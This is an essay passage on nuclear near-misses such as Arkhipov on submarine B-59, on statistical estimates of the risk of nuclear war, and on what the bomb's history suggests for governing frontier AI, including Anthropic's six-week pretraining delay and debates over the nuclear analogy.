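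Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be aboard. According to the fullest account, in a collection published by the National Security Archive (2022), the boat surfaced that night to recharge its batteries. Aircraft flew over at twenty or thirty metres, shone searchlights and fired cannon past the hull. Savitsky took this for an attack, ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. He could not get below at once because a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

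Sherwin, who in 1962 was a young officer in an American anti-submarine squadron, concludes that the world avoided nuclear war because Arkhipov happened to be on that submarine. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The fullest account comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. The crew members who support it did not see what happened on the tower, and Savitsky had died before the story came out. Arkhipov spoke about it in public once, in 1997. He mentioned neither his own part nor a nuclear torpedo, and said only that after a couple of minutes it "became clear" that the aircraft were not attacking. He did concede that a captain in that position might have dived and then felt entitled to fight. He plainly hated the publicity, which he saw as an attempt to blacken the Soviet navy, so his silence is only weak evidence against the story.

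Other writers think the danger has been exaggerated. Voorhees, in *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers*, argues that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had any intention of starting a nuclear war and that much of their threatening language was posturing. They made the important decisions themselves, sometimes ignored their closest advisers, and sent reassuring messages through private channels. On this view, the crisis ended quickly because nuclear weapons had frightened both men so badly. Voorhees cites Khrushchev's fury at the officers who shot down the U-2 as proof of how much he wanted peace. It is good proof of that, but Khrushchev was furious because his own missile crew had acted without his approval.

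Stern agrees that Kennedy would never have chosen nuclear war but doubts that wanting peace was enough. The Soviet embassy in Washington had no direct telephone or radio line to the Kremlin, so it sent coded telegrams through Western Union. The bicycle couriers sometimes stopped to eat or flirt, and a message could take up to twelve hours. At least one Soviet commander in Cuba secretly moved nuclear warheads to his missile base without permission. Fidel Castro, whom nobody controlled, urged Khrushchev to strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded. Stern finds it almost inconceivable that the thirteen-day crisis could be repeated a hundred times and end peacefully every time.

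William Perry, who later became Secretary of Defense, worked in 1962 on the team that prepared daily intelligence reports for Kennedy. In *My Journey at the Nuclear Brink*, he credits luck as much as good management with preventing nuclear war, partly because he saw how often the decision-makers' information was wrong. Plokhy goes further in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think* and puts "sheer luck" first. That ranking seems hard to defend, because luck could only help while both leaders were looking for a way out. If Kennedy had ordered the invasion, Arkhipov's calm on B-59 would have made little difference.

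Tertrais (2017) makes the broadest case against luck in *"On the brink"—really?*, which examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. With rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful, and Tertrais rates the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant". The study is a useful check on looser stories about near misses, but 49 good outcomes are limited evidence that the risk was low. If each event had carried a five per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the world would still have had about a one in twelve chance of avoiding it every time.

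### Russell's tightrope

American universities used to teach the crisis as a model of good management. The United States Institute of Peace quotes a description of Kennedy's policy in those courses as the swaying of an "accomplished (or lucky) tightrope artist". A spectator at one performance has no way of telling which adjective is right, and this is the difficulty behind Russell's tightrope. His figures were ten safe minutes and two hundred years. (Carlin remembered the longer one as fifty years when he spoke to Fridman.)

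Two hundred years contain about 10.5 million ten-minute periods. The walker has at least even odds of lasting that long only if his chance of falling in each period is no higher than about one in 15 million. Ten safe minutes are far too few to show that his risk is that low.

Russell also gave a reason to expect the risk to persist. In *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, he compares brinkmanship to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The drivers may survive several rounds, but each time they swerve they have more pride to recover in the next. Khrushchev's move into Cuba, after the Americans had exposed his missile bluff, looks much like this.

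If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, p, then the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)^n, because the world must avoid nuclear war in each of those years. From 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, to 2026, there have been 77 years without a nuclear war.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of no war in 77 years | Chance of no war in 200 years |
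|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 82% |
| 1% | 46% | 13% |
| 3.8% | 5% | less than 0.1% |

If the yearly risk were constant at about 3.8 per cent, a run of 77 quiet years would happen only one time in twenty. Statisticians would therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly risk has been no higher than that. They could not say much more, because the quiet years are only about twice as likely at a risk of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. The difference between those two risks matters a great deal over two centuries.

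Russell was too sure when he said in 1957 that nuclear war was a statistical near-certainty. *From Protest to Survival*, a pair of lectures from some thirty years later, notes that the war had not come but predicts that it probably would within another thirty years without some dramatic change in world affairs. Those years have also passed without a nuclear war, though the end of the Cold War was arguably such a change.

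Hellman tries to learn more from the same history by looking at how close the bad years came to nuclear war. His example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until one crashed in July 2000 after a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank. Its tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank, so an engineer could have seen the danger before the crash. Hellman treats crises between nuclear powers like the burst tyres and estimates a risk on the order of one per cent a year.

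His inputs are rough. For B-59, he suggests a chance of about 25 per cent that the torpedo would have been used, reasoning that one of the two officers involved wanted to fire it. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* holds that nobody can put a number on the danger of 1962. But even a very crude estimate can be useful. Governments could safely rely on deterrence indefinitely if the annual risk were one in a hundred million, about that of an extinction-level asteroid strike, but not if it were one per cent. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still distinguish between those two levels of risk.

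A more serious objection is that the risk has not been constant. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If the lower figure is right, and the war would have been nuclear, that one month carried as much risk as forty years at one per cent a year. If the other 76 years carried a risk of only 0.1 per cent each, the chance of avoiding nuclear war over the whole period was about 62 per cent, and nearly all of the danger came from a single decision to send missiles to Cuba. The outlook for the next 77 years would then depend mostly on whether anyone makes another decision like it. Hellman accepts that the risk varies but uses a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such crisis will come.

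Deterrence may also have become safer with practice. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, so urgent messages no longer depended on a bicycle messenger. Neither side has since tried anything quite as reckless as the Cuban deployment. But leaders can draw the wrong lesson from a success. *The unbearable lightness of luck*, an article on how people remember these crises, warns that overconfidence in the ability to control nuclear weapons is dangerous. The secrecy about Turkey encouraged this overconfidence by hiding the concession, so later politicians admired only the firmness.

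Finally, only survivors can look back at the record, which is the same bias that came up in the online argument about Truman. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence of safety from a disaster that would leave no one alive. The effect is smaller for the war that Kennedy and Khrushchev might have fought. It would have killed hundreds of millions of people, mostly in the northern hemisphere, but people in countries such as Argentina or New Zealand would probably have survived to write its history.

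## What the bomb suggests about later dangerous technologies

### Carlin's bet on how civilisation ends

Carlin drew a wider lesson from the Cuban Missile Crisis when he talked to Lex Fridman in 2020. Fridman asked him to bet on how human civilisation would destroy itself, and suggested nuclear weapons, ordinary war, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Carlin chose environmental damage, which Fridman had not listed, and did not address AI. He meant more than climate change, a label he finds "far too narrow", and told Fridman to look at the trash.

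One of his reasons was the number of people who have to agree. He trusts individuals but thinks people in groups behave more like a herd. In 1962 the decision lay with Kennedy, so one man's ethics could count, but no one person can decide for everyone on the environment. Carlin guessed that about 85 per cent of the world's people would have to accept sacrifices, and that Americans could not do it alone while China carried on as before. This is a collective action problem, like the one Fermi and Rabi saw in the hydrogen bomb, but with billions of participants.

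Fridman answered that charismatic leaders would emerge when the world needed them. Carlin asked what would happen if they emerged at different times, if one emerged in a country that didn't matter much, or if one turned out to be another Hitler. He expected ordinary self-interest to matter more than either love or evil, as with a coal miner who hears that coal is hurting the earth but has a family to feed.

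Carlin's other reason was that nuclear weapons kill quickly, and he thinks evolution has prepared people for immediate threats. Anyone who considers attacking China with nuclear weapons understands that 50 million people could be dead tomorrow, and this holds leaders back. A warning that the planet will die in three generations has no such effect, because most people are too worried about today.

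Both reasons are plausible, but the ozone layer is a counterexample to each. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. The damage was gradual and invisible without instruments, yet two years later governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible, and every UN member eventually joined the agreement. It helped that a small number of companies made those chemicals and could sell substitutes. Changing those companies' behaviour was much easier than persuading everyone who owned a refrigerator.

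The bomb only partly fits what Carlin says about speed. A decision to launch is sudden, but the arsenals grew over decades, through steps that each looked reasonable at the time. The hopeful part of Carlin's story is that leaders have refrained from using nuclear weapons since Nagasaki, but the Americans and Soviets showed little restraint in building them until they had tens of thousands. For a technology that is dangerous as soon as someone builds or releases it, the building of the hydrogen bomb is therefore a closer and more discouraging precedent than the Cuban missile crisis.

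Carlin saw a way around the collective action problem. He told Fridman that he admired Elon Musk's electric cars more than his rockets because Musk had not asked anyone to make a sacrifice. A driver who cared nothing for the environment might still buy a Tesla because it was the better car. Ozone-safe refrigerators worked in much the same way. Nuclear disarmament has never had an equivalent because no government has found a substitute for the bomb that it prefers.

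### Applying his reasons to AI

AI came up in a later conversation, Kmele Foster's interview with Carlin for Big Think, *Dan Carlin on the myth of a shared reality*. The last chapter is headed "Stop calling AI a product when it's a weapon". The heading is Big Think's and may be blunter than anything Carlin said. Calling AI a weapon is also a much weaker claim than comparing it to the bomb, as most weapons cannot end civilisation.

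Carlin's remark about the internet near the start of the interview is more useful. As a "history nut", he would normally compare the present with similar periods in the past, but he calls the internet "the big X", an element that did not exist before. If the internet weakens such comparisons, AI presumably does too, though Carlin does not say so there.

Carlin also did not apply his two reasons to AI when he talked to Fridman. Applying them requires asking how many actors must hold back, how visible the harm is beforehand, and whether one leader can stop it. The answers below are not Carlin's.

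The number of actors involved in AI falls between those for the bomb and pollution. Few organisations can train the most capable models, but there are more of them than there were nuclear powers in 1962, and they are close in capability. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

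Those gaps limit what anyone can achieve by stopping alone. If the leading company stopped for good, its nearest rival would probably reach the same point a few months later. If every American company stopped, a Chinese developer would get there within about a year. The followers might slow down without a leader to copy, so the delay could be longer, but it seems unlikely to stretch to decades.

If the worry is misuse, far more people have to behave, because anyone with access to a capable model could do harm. Fridman suggested to Carlin that terrorists have not set off a nuclear weapon because people wicked enough to try are too incompetent to succeed. Carlin flatly disagreed and pointed to the September 11 attacks. He added that a can of gasoline and a lighter, used repeatedly in the right places, could bring down a society. Even if Fridman was right about nuclear weapons, his argument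 depends on skill being scarce. An AI model that supplied the missing skill would remove that protection, which is one reason developers worry about biological weapons.

The consequences of a decision are harder to see with AI than with the bomb. A nuclear attack kills people within minutes of a decision that everyone recognises as momentous, whereas the head of a company releasing an AI model sees only a product launch. Rebecca Gibbons observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that the harm from a model comes later, when people use it for malicious ends at scale.

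*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, compares AI with nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting, and the effects would be complex and uncertain. The history of the idea is also a warning, because scientists worked it out only in the early 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union already had more than 50,000 warheads between them. Governments had by then planned for nuclear war for almost forty years without knowing about what may be its deadliest consequence.

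If AI models began to design their own successors with little human help, a danger that had looked distant for years might arrive in months. Carlin has faith that people can rouse themselves when they face a disaster like the imminent explosion of Krypton, Superman's home planet, but they would have to notice the danger while they could still do something about it.

### Amodei's six-week delay

Whether one leader can stop AI is now partly a practical question. Gibbons compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of company heads such as Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the comparison is a useful warning about leaving so much to individuals. Carlin's reading of 1962 gives more reason to rely on one leader, but his story also includes Truman, who had the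 same authority and may not have known that Hiroshima was a city.

In November 2026 Amodei used some of his power to hold back. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz presents the announcement as a sequel to Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown.

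Amodei wrote that no accident or security breach caused the delay. This is slight evidence against Carlin's pessimism, because a company in a close race gave up time over a danger that was not yet immediate.

Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run probably had a tiny effect on the race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks largely because Anthropic paused only one stage of the work and continued its research, so it should start the training run with better methods.

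The forecast depends on a model of AI research that nobody can check yet, and days of delay only partly measure what Amodei wanted. If the six weeks prevent someone from stealing the AI model, they were worthwhile even if its capabilities arrive on schedule.

Still, the estimate shows how Amodei's position differs from Kennedy's. Kennedy could prevent the bombing of Cuba by refusing to order it, because no one else was going to do it, whereas Anthropic's rivals continue training if it stops. Amodei is closer to Truman in January 1950, deciding whether to build a hydrogen bomb that the Soviets might build anyway. (They tested a bomb of the same advanced type in 1955.) Truman could not have prevented such a weapon just by refusing to build it.

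The forecasters found that a waiting period, though it sounds more modest, would be more effective than a single pause. Its effects add up because it applies to one model after another. As an experiment, Amodei also committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. If that rule applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as a legal requirement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

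Amodei's broader strategy resembles what Carlin admired in Tesla. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices help a company attract staff and customers, so competitors copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits do this, rivals almost always become more interested in the practice.

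This strategy can spread a safety practice that needs few resources. It is much less likely to spread a slowdown, because rivals may admire a company that waits but also have a reason to hurry. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He now wants legislation, which would reduce the advantage of not waiting.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much American action can achieve. Amodei calls halting AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and resume it slowly if negotiations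 failed.

Lifland has the stronger argument on timing, because a lead of a year at most is too short to allow a slowdown of many years. But his proposal carries a risk that Fermi and Rabi's pledge did not. A country that pauses AI research uses up its lead while it negotiates, whereas the Americans would have kept their atomic bombs whatever happened.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

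People have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison has prevailed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from nuclear history for governing AI.

The comparison with the bomb can support racing as well as caution. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in 2025 the Secretary of Energy called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Someone who begins the story with the Manhattan Project in 1942 can conclude that a government should win the race. Carlin begins with the people bombed in August 1945, so his listeners are more likely to wonder whether there should have been a race at all.

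Rob Maness, a retired Air Force colonel, is optimistic about the lessons of nuclear weapons policy. In his column *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Maness, 2026), he wants to apply those lessons to AI so that humans remain accountable for it. The column's themes include deterrence, arms control and non-proliferation (the effort to stop more countries from getting the bomb).

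"Taught us how to control" overstates a record that includes B-59 and a Soviet commander who moved warheads without permission. Some of the tools would also transfer better than others. Deterrence works on governments that can be found and punished, so it might discourage one state from attacking another with AI. It would do little about a model its own developers had lost control of, just as it does little about a false alarm. Non-proliferation has relied on the difficulty of making enriched uranium and plutonium. Advanced AI chips are a partial equivalent, which is why Amodei wants to keep restrictions on exporting them, but a finished model is a computer file that a thief can copy. Human accountability seems the easiest to carry over. Truman established the principle in 1948 with a refusal, although he had to keep defending it against his own generals.

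Christopher David LaRoche, a political scientist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more cautious. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), he and the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda discuss what eight decades of nuclear governance can and cannot teach about AI, a very different technology. They argue that, as with nuclear weapons, the harder and more urgent task is to govern AI at home before aiming for international frameworks.

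The early history supports them on the order of events. Congress put American atomic work under a civilian commission in 1946, the year Baruch's international plan failed, and the main non-proliferation treaty followed only in 1968. The history gives less support to the idea that domestic governance is enough, because the American stockpile grew from about a dozen bombs in 1947 to a peak of roughly 31,000 in 1967 while the civilian commission oversaw the weapons programme. Governments survived the twenty-two years it took to reach the treaty, but they will not have that long with AI if Lifland is even roughly right about its pace.

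In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue for dropping the framework altogether. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every industry, and they think the comparison with nuclear weapons raises unrealistic expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Their argument is convincing for AI in hospitals or banks, but less so for training the most powerful models, which a few companies do before anyone knows which sectors the models will affect. Those companies are in roughly the position of the chemical manufacturers facing the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but they have no equally profitable substitute to sell.

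The nuclear record may be most useful for what it shows about verification. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were harder to distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Governments went on testing underground for decades.

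A large AI training run is more like an underground test. Outsiders can see the data centre and estimate its electricity use, but they cannot easily tell what its computers are doing. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, advises governments to start technical work on verification now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between experts. Better instruments might have narrowed the gap between three inspections and seven in 1963, though they would not have made Khrushchev trust Kennedy.
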